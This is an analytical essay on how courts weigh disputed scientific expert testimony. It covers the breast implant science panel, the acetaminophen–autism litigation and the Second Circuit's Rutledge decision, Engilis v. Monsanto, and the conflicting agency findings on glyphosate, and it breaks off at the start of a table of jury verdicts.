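Pointer asked the panel whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen classic or atypical connective tissue disease or immune disorders. He did not ask about local injuries such as ruptures and painful scarring. His second question was whether other qualified scientists could disagree with the panel and still be within the bounds of "legitimate and responsible disagreement." A judge cannot easily get an answer to that from opposing witnesses.

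The recruiters had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year. The parties then submitted more than 2,000 documents, and the panel did not report until November 1998, more than two years after its appointment. Its members later said that firmer deadlines could have cut the process to a year.

All four court-appointed scientists found no reliable scientific basis for blaming implants for these diseases. The Institute of Medicine reviewed their evidence chapter by chapter. Hulka combined 20 human studies and found no meaningful link to connective tissue disease. Her combined data were large enough to detect risk increases of roughly 20 to 80 percent, depending on the disease, so a doubling of the risk would probably have shown up. Kerkvliet reported that silicone had an effect in only 2 of 17 animal models of autoimmune disease, and a weak one.

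The evidence on the plaintiffs' less specific complaints was much thinner. Tugwell looked for research on 48 symptoms and signs. For 25 of them he found no studies with usable data, for 17 no study showed a statistically significant increase, and for the other 6 the results conflicted. Some doctors had also proposed a new disease caused by silicone, but their definition required the patient to have implants, so researchers could not compare its frequency in women with and without them.

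### Cross-examination, payments and cost

The panel members expected their report to be the main product, as it would be in science, and were surprised to learn they had to testify. Lawyers questioned them in February 1999 and again in April, when the court filmed eight days of testimony to show at trials around the country. One lawyer asked a member whether she took her Hippocratic oath seriously. Pointer ruled that the members' notes and their conversations with one another were not automatically confidential.

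During the February questioning, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a professional conference unrelated to implants. This member had told the selectors about $5,000 from one manufacturer but not about $500 from another, and had also received $750 for attending a half-day conference. A statistician on the member's team, whom nobody had screened, was doing work funded by a foreign subsidiary of one of the manufacturers. The questionnaire told members to report any changes to the selectors, who had since disbanded.

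The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the whole panel and withdraw its report. He refused, finding that the contacts had not affected the member's work and that his own instructions had been unclear. He accepted that there was arguably an appearance of bias, and he let the lawyers pursue it in filmed questioning. The plaintiffs also argued that industry money had subtly biased researchers in general. Pointer answered that accepting this argument would mean rejecting many of the best-qualified academics. The payments probably did not change the result, since the sums were small and the other members reached the same conclusion. But they damaged the panel, because its main advantage over the parties' own experts was its independence.

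The experts cost about $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000. The parties paid almost $1.2 million more for lawyers to represent the experts, and editing the films had cost another $165,000 by the end of 2000. The total of about $2.3 million would be large for one lawsuit, but it comes to $84 for each of the 27,000 federal cases. Jones's panel took about four months and cost $76,000, but that was over $1,000 for each of his 70 cases.

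Hooper and colleagues found that the national report reduced what manufacturers paid to settle claims of systemic disease, and that judges cited it when they excluded experts. The report came too late for the largest remaining settlement, the $3.2 billion that Dow Corning and the claimants had agreed on in July 1998, though some observers thought the prospect of the report had pushed the plaintiffs to settle. The films, which Pointer had regarded as the panel's real product, were still unfinished in March 2001, when few cases remained.

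### Whether choosing the panel chose the answer

In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubts that appointed experts are a ready solution, because such formulas leave out how scientific evidence depends on the circumstances in which it is produced. The selectors made choices that could have mattered. They left out polymer chemists, and the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that there was no pathologist either. They also treated having no opinion as a sign of neutrality. Diamond had served on a rheumatologists' committee but still qualified, because the committee had recommended only that the rheumatologists' public statement on implants mention that more information was coming. This test becomes harder to apply as evidence accumulates, because the scientists who know the evidence best will have formed an opinion.

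Pointer told the panel to use the standard of proof customary in each member's field, and a plaintiffs' lawyer objected that scientists demand more certainty than the civil standard requires. A lower standard would hardly have helped the plaintiffs on the classic diseases, because Hulka's figures made a doubled risk unlikely. On the 25 symptoms without data, the plaintiffs lost because they had the burden of proof.

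The best check on the panel's conclusion is to compare it with those of other groups. A seven-member British group in 1998 and the Institute of Medicine's thirteen-member committee in 1999 both found no convincing evidence that implants cause connective tissue disease. The American committee included a wider range of specialists, among them experts in neurology and silicone chemistry. Groups chosen by different people therefore reached the same conclusion, although all three relied on much the same studies. Zuckerman and Lieberman (2005) objected in *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say* that most of those studies had not looked at the atypical symptoms many patients reported. The committee called local complications and repeat operations the primary safety issue with implants, an issue Pointer had excluded.

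### What researchers found later

The FDA allowed silicone implants back on the general market in 2006. Two large studies in 2018 reopened the question of autoimmune disease. An Israeli team compared about 24,600 women who had implants with four times as many who did not, and found that women with implants were about 22 percent more likely to have an autoimmune or rheumatic diagnosis. If implants caused the whole difference, they would account for about 18 percent of those women's cases, far short of the half that many courts require to prove causation. An American study of nearly 100,000 women reported rates of some autoimmune diseases several times those in the general population, but it had no comparison group of its own, many women had dropped out, and the FDA disputed its conclusions. The panel's answer now looks less final than it did in 1998, but neither study comes close to supporting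 the early verdicts.

Researchers later found that implants can cause a serious disease the panel had not considered. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link to anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system that can grow in the scar tissue around an implant. The risk comes mainly from textured implants, whether they are filled with silicone gel or salt water. A Dutch study in 2018 found that 32 of 43 women with this lymphoma in the breast had implants, compared with 1 of 146 women with other breast lymphomas. The odds ratio was about 420. Because the disease is so rare, this is close to the relative risk, which means that implants cause almost all such cases among women who have them. A woman with implants still has a very small chance of getting the disease. In 2019, when regulators knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide, the FDA asked the manufacturer Allergan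 to recall its textured implants.

The Institute of Medicine had listed texturing among the improvements to implants, because it seemed to reduce painful scarring, and had found no evidence tying implants to any specific cancer. That was a fair reading of the research in 1999. The lymphoma shows that we can infer little from a panel's negative finding about harms the panel was not asked to consider. It does not show that the plaintiffs of the 1990s were right about lupus.

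### Other ways to hear opposing experts

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, proposed what became known as the science court in 1967. Scientists on each side of a public controversy would argue and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the federal government never created a permanent science court. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values cleanly. The implant litigation supports them, because deciding whether missing data on 25 symptoms should count against the women or the manufacturers requires a value judgment.

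Australian courts use a cheaper method called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing." Each side still hires its own experts, who meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, and the judge leads a discussion in which they can question each other. One of the manufacturers' lawyers noticed a similar benefit in the implant litigation, where the parties' experts conceded more in front of the panel's scientists. But because the parties choose the experts, the discussion may not reflect the balance of scientific opinion.

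American judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a survey that Cecil and Willging published in 1993, about a fifth of federal trial judges said they had done so, and roughly half of those had done it only once. Cecil told CancerNetwork, in *judges urged appoint their own expert witnesses*, that when his team began its research in 1990, it found more articles calling for such experts than actual appointments. Many judges think presenting evidence is the parties' job, and they often don't realize they need help until a trial is near. They also have to find someone both qualified and neutral, and usually have to make the parties pay. Hooper and colleagues would reserve full panels for extraordinary cases, but they suggest a single neutral expert in the key discipline could help in many others.

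## Acetaminophen and autism: how much disagreement a judge may screen out

Most judges in disputes like the one over breast implants have no neutral scientists to help them. They read the reports of the parties' experts and decide alone which opinions a jury may hear. Judge Denise Cote of Manhattan did this in the litigation over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, also called paracetamol. Since 2022 hundreds of families have sued the manufacturer and several retailers for failing to warn that taking the drug in pregnancy might cause autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children. Cote excluded every expert the families offered on causation and ended about 550 lawsuits. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, revived them in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*, which reopened the question of how much scientific disagreement a judge may keep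 from a jury.

About 60 percent of pregnant American women take acetaminophen, according to Cote's first ruling, the Southern District of New York's *In re Acetaminophen* (2023). Doctors have few alternatives, because painkillers such as ibuprofen carry risks of miscarriage or birth defects. Untreated fever can also harm a pregnancy, so a needless warning could do damage too. About 7 percent of children worldwide have ADHD, so, as with Bendectin, many exposed children would have the disorder even if the drug were harmless.

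### Associations, family genes and siblings

Researchers cannot ethically give pregnant women a drug to see whether it harms their children, so they compare women who took acetaminophen during pregnancy with women who did not. Many have found slightly more autism or ADHD among the exposed children. Most of the relative risks that the families' experts cited fall between 1 and 2. One meta-analysis, which pooled the results of six studies, produced an estimate of 1.19 for autism, though only one of the six was statistically significant by itself. The highest prominent figure, 2.43 for ADHD (margin of error 1.41 to 4.21), came from a team that measured the drug in newborns' first stools instead of relying on mothers' reports.

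Family genetics could produce such figures even if the drug had no effect. Cote cites estimates that genetic differences account for about 80 percent of the variation in autism and 74 percent in ADHD. Some genes may make women more prone to pain, and so more likely to take painkillers, while also raising their children's risk of ADHD. Epidemiologists call this confounding, which occurs when another cause of a condition is associated with the exposure being studied.

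Suppose a study of a harmless drug covers 2,000 pregnancies. In half of them, the family is at high risk of ADHD, with 10 percent of the children developing it, and 80 percent of the mothers take the drug. In the other half, 5 percent of the children develop ADHD and 40 percent of the mothers take the drug. The exposed group then has 1,200 children, of whom 100 have ADHD (80 from the first half and 20 from the second), a rate of 8.3 percent. The unexposed group has 800 children, of whom 50 have ADHD, a rate of 6.25 percent. The relative risk is 1.33, higher than the pooled figure for autism, even though the drug has no effect.

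Comparing siblings removes much of this problem. If a woman took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, the two children share a mother and, usually, a father and a home. In the example, siblings have the same risk as each other whether or not they were exposed, so the relative risk among them falls to 1.

The largest study of this kind appeared in *JAMA* in April 2024, four months after Cote's first ruling. Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues followed about 2.48 million children born in Sweden from 1995 to 2019. About 186,000 of them, or 7.5 percent, had mothers whose records showed acetaminophen use during pregnancy. In an ordinary comparison, the exposed children were 5 percent more likely to be diagnosed with autism and 7 percent more likely to be diagnosed with ADHD. Both differences disappeared in the comparison between siblings. The exposed siblings' risk was 0.98 times that of the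 unexposed siblings for each disorder, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04 for autism and from 0.94 to 1.02 for ADHD.

Andrea Baccarelli, the dean of Harvard's school of public health and the families' main expert, had already argued in his report for the court that sibling comparisons understate real effects. He reasoned that if the drug causes harm partly through genetic factors that siblings share, a comparison that cancels out those factors also removes part of the harm from the estimate.

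Poor records also weaken the Swedish study. Only 7.5 percent of the women were recorded as taking the drug, which seems too low for one so common, and a woman who reported it in one pregnancy may well have taken it in the other. Suppose the drug raises the risk by 20 percent, and four fifths of the supposedly unexposed siblings were in fact exposed. Their average risk would then be 16 percent above normal, and the measured ratio would be 1.20/1.16, or about 1.03. That is within the study's margin of error for autism and just outside it for ADHD. The study is strong evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

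Baccarelli and three colleagues published a review in the journal *Environmental Health* in August 2025. It covered 46 studies of neurodevelopmental disorders, of which 27 reported a link with acetaminophen, 9 reported none and 4 found less illness among exposed children. They considered the studies too different to pool into one figure, but found that the better ones were more likely to report a link. They called the evidence consistent with an association and advised pregnant women to limit their use of the drug. The count of studies is less persuasive than it looks, because most of them could share the same flaw, such as failing to account for family genetics.

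### Why Cote excluded the experts

Cote ruled on 18 December 2023, less than three weeks after the amended Rule 702 took effect. Foley & Lardner's *Acetaminophen MDL* (2024) calls her ruling one of the first to analyse the new text. She called the experts on both sides "eminently qualified" and decided from their written reports, their sworn pretrial testimony and the lawyers' arguments, without hearing any of the experts in person. She also invited the US government to comment on a warning the families had drafted. The government declined to take a position but pointed her to the FDA's 2023 conclusion that the evidence was "unable to support a determination of causality."

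She mainly criticized Baccarelli, who had relied on the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations that the British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. They include how strong the association is, whether different researchers find it consistently, whether larger doses do more harm, and whether a biological explanation is plausible. Epidemiologists do not require every item on the list, so the conclusion depends heavily on the judgment of the person applying it.

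Cote first objected that Baccarelli had pooled different conditions. His single analysis covered autism, ADHD and symptoms associated with either, and it included studies in which no child had a diagnosis. Cote said that the two disorders have distinct diagnostic criteria and that the families were suing over diagnoses, not symptoms. She also thought pooling hid how thin the research on autism was. This is a serious concern because most of the evidence is about ADHD, so combining the two can make the case for autism look stronger than it is.

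Cote also found that Baccarelli had cited studies selectively. Two studies had compared siblings in the same population. The earlier one measured symptoms of ADHD and found an association that persisted among siblings, while the later one measured diagnoses and found that the association disappeared. Cote said Baccarelli had not explained why he treated them differently. A third study found that fathers' use was also associated with ADHD. A drug that a man takes before conception never reaches the fetus, so this result suggests that something about the family is a more likely cause than the drug. Baccarelli suggested that fathers' use might reflect mothers' use, since couples share medicine cabinets, but Cote dismissed this as speculation.

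Finally, Cote thought the expert had applied several of the criteria too loosely. He claimed that risk rose with dose, although the studies had recorded days of use and not amounts. He called a biological mechanism plausible, although scientists had only hypotheses about one. He also drew stronger conclusions from studies than their authors had.

Some plaintiffs later hired another epidemiologist, Roberta Ness, who avoided the pooling problem by giving an opinion only on ADHD. In *In re Acetaminophen* (2024), Cote excluded her as well, holding that Ness had not properly accounted for genetics and had chosen selectively among the studies.

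### The government's warning

The government changed its public message while the families' appeal was pending. On 22 September 2025 President Trump urged pregnant women not to take Tylenol because of a supposed link to autism. Bloomberg Law's *This Week in the Circuits* (2025) reported that the warning lacked widely accepted support. The FDA moved to change the drug's label but did not endorse the causal claim. The agency advised doctors to minimise unnecessary use in pregnancy but acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive, according to Expert Institute's *Second Circuit Reconsiders Expert Exclusion in Tylenol Autism Litigation*.

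The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists replied that acetaminophen remained safe in pregnancy and that the full body of research did not support the announcement. The European Medicines Agency and the British medicines regulator left their advice unchanged, and the World Health Organization said there was no conclusive evidence of a link.

An agency may warn people about a risk that it cannot prove, so the FDA's position was consistent. But the episode shows a problem with Cote's approach of asking the government for its view. An agency's scientists know the evidence better than a judge does, but elected officials can change what the agency tells the public without a comparable change in the science. The appeals judges heard argument two months after the announcement and gave it no weight. Judge Guido Calabresi, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that the debate had become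 political and said the court was deciding only a question about the rules of evidence.

### Which experts the Second Circuit restored

| Expert | Proposed testimony | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Baccarelli, epidemiologist | Acetaminophen in pregnancy can cause autism and ADHD | Restored |
| Eric Hollander, psychiatrist | The two disorders overlap enough to analyse together | Restored on this point only |
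| Brandon Pearson, toxicologist | Animal and laboratory studies show how the drug could do harm | Restored |
| Robert Cabrera, birth defects specialist | The drug causes both disorders | Still excluded |
| Stan Louie, clinical pharmacist | At least 28 days of use doubles the risk | Still excluded |
| Roberta Ness, epidemiologist | The drug causes ADHD | Left for Cote to reconsider |

Calabresi said the court was not deciding whether acetaminophen causes either disorder. The court also rejected the companies' argument that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law on the matter. Federal rules require a general pregnancy warning on the label, but the court held that they do not forbid a more specific one.

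The court judged the experts on the evidence Cote had before her. Calabresi noted that researchers had since published numerous relevant studies and left it to Cote to invite the parties to address them. He therefore did not use the Swedish study or Baccarelli's 2025 review in his opinion, and the restored testimony may already be out of date.

### Unreliable method or reasonable disagreement

Calabresi compared the experts' methods with those scientists use outside litigation. He pointed out that independent researchers had also pooled autism and ADHD when applying the Bradford Hill criteria, and that the FDA had reviewed a broad group of neurobehavioural outcomes. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol when the suits began, had done much the same in an internal review, and its scientists had even counted the measurement of milder symptoms as a strength of one study. This makes it hard for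 the company to argue in court that the method is unscientific. Calabresi added that pooling would be unreliable for conditions with less in common.

He applied the same test to the individual criteria. Cote had cited no scientific authority for requiring exact doses, and reviewers outside the litigation had accepted days of use as a substitute. Biological plausibility requires a mechanism that is credible but need not be proven. He observed that scientists would not need the criteria if they already knew the mechanism.

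Calabresi then said that an expert cherry-picks by ignoring or discrediting contrary results, but may prefer one study to another for a coherent scientific reason. Baccarelli had explained why he thought sibling studies were biased toward finding no effect, and the later one acknowledged that limitation. He had also claimed little for either study. The researchers who looked at fathers' use had themselves suggested that the drug might affect sperm, in which case fathers' use would not be a reliable check. Without endorsing Baccarelli's arguments, Calabresi said that scientists have such disagreements among themselves and that a jury should decide whose argument is better.

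The two exclusions he upheld show what a judge may still screen out. Cabrera found all but one of the Bradford Hill criteria satisfied, but he never explained how much weight each deserved. A juror who rejected one of his findings could not have known whether his conclusion still held.

Louie told the court that three studies showed a doubled risk of autism and ADHD diagnoses after 28 days of use, but none of the three had examined autism diagnoses. He also mistook an average for the risk after 28 days. The researchers had grouped together all the women who took the drug for anywhere from about four weeks to an entire pregnancy. If half of them took it for a month and had a relative risk of 1.2, and the other half took it for much longer and had a relative risk of 2.8, the group would average 2.0 even though a month of use raised the risk by only 20 percent.

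Pearson is the hardest case. The drug made rodents more active in some of his animal studies and less active in others, and he treated both results as signs that it disturbs brain development. Cote took this to mean that inconsistency did not matter to him. Her worry has some force, since a theory that fits every outcome cannot be tested, but a study that found no change would count against Pearson's theory. He also discussed three laboratory studies that found no damage to nerve cells and gave a reason for discounting each, such as a dose too small to have an effect. Calabresi thought this discussion was enough.

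### *Engilis* and the presumption of admission

Eleven months before *Rutledge*, the Ninth Circuit seemed to take the opposite view. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his Florida homes for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. An oncologist, Andrew Schneider, concluded that Roundup had caused it. He used differential etiology, a standard method in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an illness and eliminates them one by one. The appeal concerned only specific causation, not the science of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient.

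Schneider had ruled out obesity as a cause because a fact sheet of unclear origin described Engilis as not obese. Under questioning, he saw medical records showing a body mass index of about 33, above the usual threshold of 30, and conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer. He accepted that some published studies disagreed, but relied on having seen both fat and thin patients with the disease and on an article he had found on Google the night before. His report had discussed none of this research.

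The trial judge excluded him, and Judge Morgan Christen upheld the decision in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had described Rule 702 as favouring admission, but Christen wrote that "there is no presumption in favor of admission", because the side offering an expert must always prove reliability. She also explained that, despite the much-quoted phrase "shaky but admissible" from *Daubert*, shaky testimony must still be admissible before a jury can hear it.

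Lawyers who defend manufacturers welcomed the opinion. Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit Gets on Board with the Rule 702 Amendments* contrasts it with a recent Sixth Circuit ruling, in which the court upheld an exclusion but, in the firm's view, overlooked the amendments. But Christen said the case would have come out the same way under the old wording, and that the 2023 amendment clarified a burden of proof her court had long recognised.

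### The case against *Rutledge*, and for it

David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, makes three criticisms in Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026). He says the court relied on *Daubert* and other cases that predate the amendments, and that it claimed to defer to Cote but in practice decided the matter afresh. His main objection is that Calabresi described a judge's task as shielding juries from testimony "outside the boundaries of ordinary scientific discourse", which Calabresi equated with "junk science". Bernstein argues that much unreliable testimony is better than junk, but Rule 702 still excludes it. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, adds that the court asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted when it should have asked whether the experts had applied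 those methods reliably and had enough evidence.

The first criticism is weak. Calabresi quotes the 2023 text in full and discusses the amendment in a long footnote, where he tells trial judges to take a "hard look" at how experts apply their methods without deciding who is correct. The third criticism is right about the sentence but wrong about the result. Neither Cabrera nor Louie offered junk science, but their testimony remained excluded because of how they had applied their methods. This also answers much of Alexander's complaint.

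The criticism about deference is the best of the three. Under *Joiner*, an appeals court should reverse only for abuse of discretion, which the Second Circuit takes to mean a "manifestly erroneous" ruling. Cote had imposed requirements about doses and mechanisms that epidemiologists do not impose, and an appeals court can fairly call that an error of principle. But when she read the study of fathers, she had considered a particular explanation and found it unconvincing. It is hard to see why that was manifestly wrong when Calabresi himself said that questioning Baccarelli's logic was not unreasonable.

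Defenders of *Rutledge* can reply that a judge deserves no deference when deciding a question that belongs to the jury. The committee that drafted the 2023 amendment repeated in its notes that experts need only be reliable, which is a lower standard than being correct. Three epidemiologists filed a brief supporting the families. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* reads the decision as a limit on overzealous gatekeeping and a search for middle ground. The field was also divided. In 2021, thirteen scientists, with 78 co-signers, published a statement urging caution about acetaminophen in pregnancy, and other scientists and medical bodies published objections. If a judge could exclude one side of such a debate for being less convincing, juries would hear only about questions that scientists had already settled.

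That last argument is limited because the 2021 statement called for caution without concluding that the drug causes either disorder, while Baccarelli told the court that it does. Scientists who disagree about whether to warn pregnant women may still agree about causation, so a judge should check that the disagreement an expert relies on is about the claim he wants to make in court.

The legal rules in *Rutledge* and *Engilis* are compatible. Both courts put the burden on the side offering the expert, require a sound method reliably applied, and let the jury decide whether the expert is right. Schneider would have failed in New York for much the same reason as Louie, because neither had supported a crucial step. Christen found that Schneider's report lacked a discussion of contrary studies, which Baccarelli's report provided at length.

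The two opinions differ in emphasis. Christen took an older Ninth Circuit remark about "junk science" and warned that avoiding that label is not enough, whereas Calabresi used the label to describe the purpose of gatekeeping. Trial judges often rely on memorable phrases, as some did with "shaky but admissible", so the opinions may lead to different results in close cases. A Ninth Circuit ruling on a trial judge who had excluded an expert as thorough as Baccarelli would be a better test of conflict.

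### Back before the trial judge

Kenvue, which now makes Tylenol, and several retailers asked the Second Circuit to reconsider. Hollingsworth LLP (2026) announced in late August that it would file a supporting brief with the Atlantic Legal Foundation. The court had refused by mid-October, as Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reports. The companies have 90 days from the refusal to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

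If the ruling stands, Cote still has to decide the families' objections to the companies' experts, which became moot when she excluded the families' own experts. She may also ask both sides about the newer studies. The Second Circuit left open whether the families' evidence, weighed against everything else, is enough for a trial.

The families would then have to prove specific causation, which the parties had agreed to postpone. At the pooled relative risk of 1.19, the formula (RR − 1)/RR attributes only 16 percent of autism cases among exposed children to the drug, far below the half that many courts require. The study of newborns' stools found a ratio of 2.43 for ADHD, which would give 59 percent, but it did not control for family genetics. The testimony of Louie, the expert who claimed that 28 or more days of use in pregnancy doubles the risk, remains excluded.

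## Glyphosate: the same evidence before agencies, juries and the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit could resolve *Engilis* without deciding whether the glyphosate in Roundup can cause cancer, but other bodies have had to answer that question, and they disagree. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its main concern was non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), a group of cancers of the white blood cells. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has held since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan agree.

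Monsanto began selling Roundup in 1974, and the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The companies have faced many thousands of lawsuits from people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The agencies, judges and juries had largely the same research, but they were answering different questions.

| Who decided | What they had to decide | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer at some dose? | Probably |
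| EPA, 2017 | Does it endanger people who use it as the label directs? | No |
| A federal trial judge, 2018 | Did the plaintiffs' experts use reliable methods? | Three of them did |
| Three California juries, 2018–19 | Did Roundup contribute to this person's cancer, and should Monsanto have warned of it? | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, 2022 | Did EPA support its cancer finding and follow its own guidelines? | No |
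| European Commission, 2023 | Does glyphosate still qualify for sale? | Yes, until 2033 |
| US Supreme Court, 2026 | May a state require a cancer warning that EPA has not? | No |

### Why IARC and the regulators disagreed

IARC classifies hazards, so its categories rank how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. This is why processed meat is in the same group as tobacco smoke. The 17 experts who reviewed glyphosate found "limited" evidence in humans, meaning a believable association that chance, bias or confounding might still explain. They also found "sufficient" evidence in rodents, and under IARC's rules that combination normally leads to a classification of "probably carcinogenic".

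IARC and EPA reached different conclusions partly because they ask different questions, but the experts also disagreed about the hazard. EPA's *Glyphosate*, the agency's public page on the chemical, explains that IARC asks whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while EPA looks at the exposures it expects in practice. However, EPA's phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is one of the hazard categories in the agency's guidelines. The European Chemicals Agency, whose risk committee classifies chemicals by hazard alone, also decided that glyphosate does not warrant a cancer classification.

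IARC and EPA reached different conclusions partly because they read different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence. Regulators also use the long and expensive animal studies that manufacturers must submit, most of them unpublished. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for Roundup plaintiffs, compared the tests for genetic damage that the two agencies listed. He reported in 2019 that EPA had relied mostly on company studies, 99 percent of which found no damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70 percent of which found damage. The gap does not show which set is more accurate, because manufacturers want negative results and journals prefer positive ones. The company studies also follow standard protocols that academic studies often don't.

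IARC's rule could also exclude evidence in Monsanto's favour. Aaron Blair, the epidemiologist who chaired its panel, knew of unpublished results from a large American study of farmers that showed no link with NHL. The panel could not consider them, though he later testified that they would have lowered its estimate of the risk.

The agencies also differed in what they assessed. Regulators mostly assess pure glyphosate, while IARC also considered studies of the products that farmers and gardeners spray. These products contain surfactants, chemicals that help the spray stick to leaves and penetrate them. Some surfactants are more toxic to cells than glyphosate is, and the EU banned one common type from glyphosate products in 2016. The product matters most for a plaintiff who used Roundup, but there are few long-term animal studies of it.

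### Four mice with tumours

The most technical disagreement was over how to test the animal data. In a 1993 study, researchers gave three groups of 50 male mice different doses of glyphosate and left a fourth group untreated. Four mice on the highest dose developed a rare cancer of the blood vessels, and none of the 150 mice in the other groups did.

A pairwise test compares only the highest-dose group with the untreated one. If four tumours fell at random among those 100 mice, all four would land in the high-dose group about 6 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. A trend test uses every group to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If the four tumours fell at random among all 200 mice, all four would land in the highest-dose group only about 0.4 percent of the time, well below that cutoff.

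IARC relied on trend tests. EPA ran both trend tests and pairwise comparisons, but discounted several significant trends when the pairwise comparison was not significant. It also gave little weight to tumours that appeared only at 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day or more, as in this study. A 70-kilogram person would have to swallow 70 grams of glyphosate a day to match that dose, about 2,000 times the EU's acceptable daily intake. That is a good reason to doubt that residues in food cause cancer, but a weaker reason to say that glyphosate is no hazard, because researchers use high doses to make rare effects visible in small groups of animals.

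In another study, a single mouse could change whether the result was statistically significant. Monsanto submitted the study in 1983. Kidney tumours had appeared in 3 of 50 male mice on the highest dose, 1 of 50 on the middle dose and none of the other 98. EPA provisionally called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985, largely because of this result. A pathologist working for Monsanto then re-examined the slides and reported a tumour in an untreated mouse. Including that tumour raises the probability of getting so strong a trend by chance from about 2 percent to 6.5 percent, so EPA's later analysis found no significant trend. IARC also accepted the extra tumour, but it used an approximate version of the test, got 3.4 percent, and counted the result as positive.

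Regulators had a sound reason to be wary of isolated results. Pathologists look for tumours in dozens of organs in both sexes, and there are more than a dozen long-term rodent studies of glyphosate. If a chemical were harmless, about two of every 40 independent comparisons would still be statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance. But the right response is to decide in advance how to treat such results, and this issue became a problem for EPA in court.

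### What studies of people found

The largest human study is the Agricultural Health Study, a US government project that enrolled licensed pesticide applicators, mostly farmers, in Iowa and North Carolina between 1993 and 1997. Participants described their pesticide use, and researchers tracked who developed cancer. Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues published the results for glyphosate in 2018. Of the 54,251 applicators, 44,932 had used glyphosate. Among all applicators, including those who had never used it, 575 developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL) by 2012 or 2013. The quarter of users with the heaviest use had 0.87 times the NHL risk of applicators who had never used glyphosate, with a margin of error from 0.64 to 1.20.

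Because the researchers asked about pesticides before anyone fell ill, a diagnosis could not influence the answers. The study's weakness is its measure of exposure. More than a third of the applicators did not complete a follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their later use statistically. Glyphosate use was rising fast at the time because farmers had begun planting crops engineered to survive it. As in the Swedish study of acetaminophen, mistakes about who was exposed can hide a modest effect. Andreotti and colleagues tested for this problem and found little sign that their estimates had distorted the result.

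Most of the evidence for a link comes from case-control studies, which compare the past pesticide use reported by people with NHL and by healthy people. These studies can include many more patients, but patients may try harder than healthy people to remember what they used. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients and 100 of 1,000 healthy people once used a harmless weedkiller. If all 100 patients remember using it but only 75 of the healthy users do, the odds ratio will be about 1.37.

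In 2019, Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the farmers' study with five case-control studies. Three of the five authors had sat on a scientific panel that advised EPA about glyphosate in 2016. The team reasoned that any real effect would be clearest in the most exposed people, so they used the figure for that group from each study where they could. The pooled relative risk was 1.41, with a confidence interval of 1.13 to 1.75. For the case-control studies alone, it was 1.84.

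The result depends on which of the figures that Andreotti and colleagues reported for the heaviest users in the farmers' study goes into the calculation. Zhang and colleagues used 1.12, which counts only exposure at least 20 years earlier, on the theory that lymphoma develops slowly. Using the main figure of 0.87 instead gives a result of about 1.25, with a margin of error that reaches down to 1.00. The evidence is consistent with a small increase in risk, but also with no increase and some people misremembering their exposure.

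On their own, even the higher estimates would not help most plaintiffs. The formula (RR − 1)/RR gives the share of exposed people's cases attributable to the weedkiller, which is 29 percent at 1.41 and 46 percent at 1.84. Plaintiffs could instead point to studies of more frequent users. A Swedish team, for example, had reported an odds ratio of 2.36 for people who sprayed glyphosate on more than ten days in their lives, though with a margin of error from 1.04 to 5.37.

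### A sceptical judge lets the experts testify

Judge Vince Chhabria of San Francisco managed the federal Roundup lawsuits. He heard a week of scientific testimony in March 2018 and ruled on the experts that July. He held that IARC's classification could not prove the plaintiffs' case by itself because IARC had assessed only hazard. Plaintiffs had to show that glyphosate can cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma at exposures people experience. He excluded experts whose analysis did not go far enough beyond IARC's hazard assessment.

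Chhabria thought the evidence as a whole was too equivocal for a firm conclusion that glyphosate causes NHL, and he doubted the credibility of experts who were confident that it did. He admitted three of them anyway: the epidemiologist Beate Ritz, the pathologist Dennis Weisenburger and the biostatistician Christopher Portier, who had advised IARC's panel. Ritz, for example, had explained why she trusted the farmers' study less than the case-control studies, and her criticism of its exposure data was one that epidemiologists make outside court. Chhabria also believed that Ninth Circuit precedent required more tolerance of borderline experts than other courts showed. (The exclusion that the Ninth Circuit later upheld in *Engilis* was also his.)

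His decision was consistent with his doubts, since a judge may admit experts he thinks are probably wrong. The drawback is that jurors heard from experts the best-informed judge in the litigation did not believe.

### Three verdicts and an unreliable review

The first three cases to reach a jury all ended in large awards, which judges later cut.

| Plaintiff | Jury's award | Final award |
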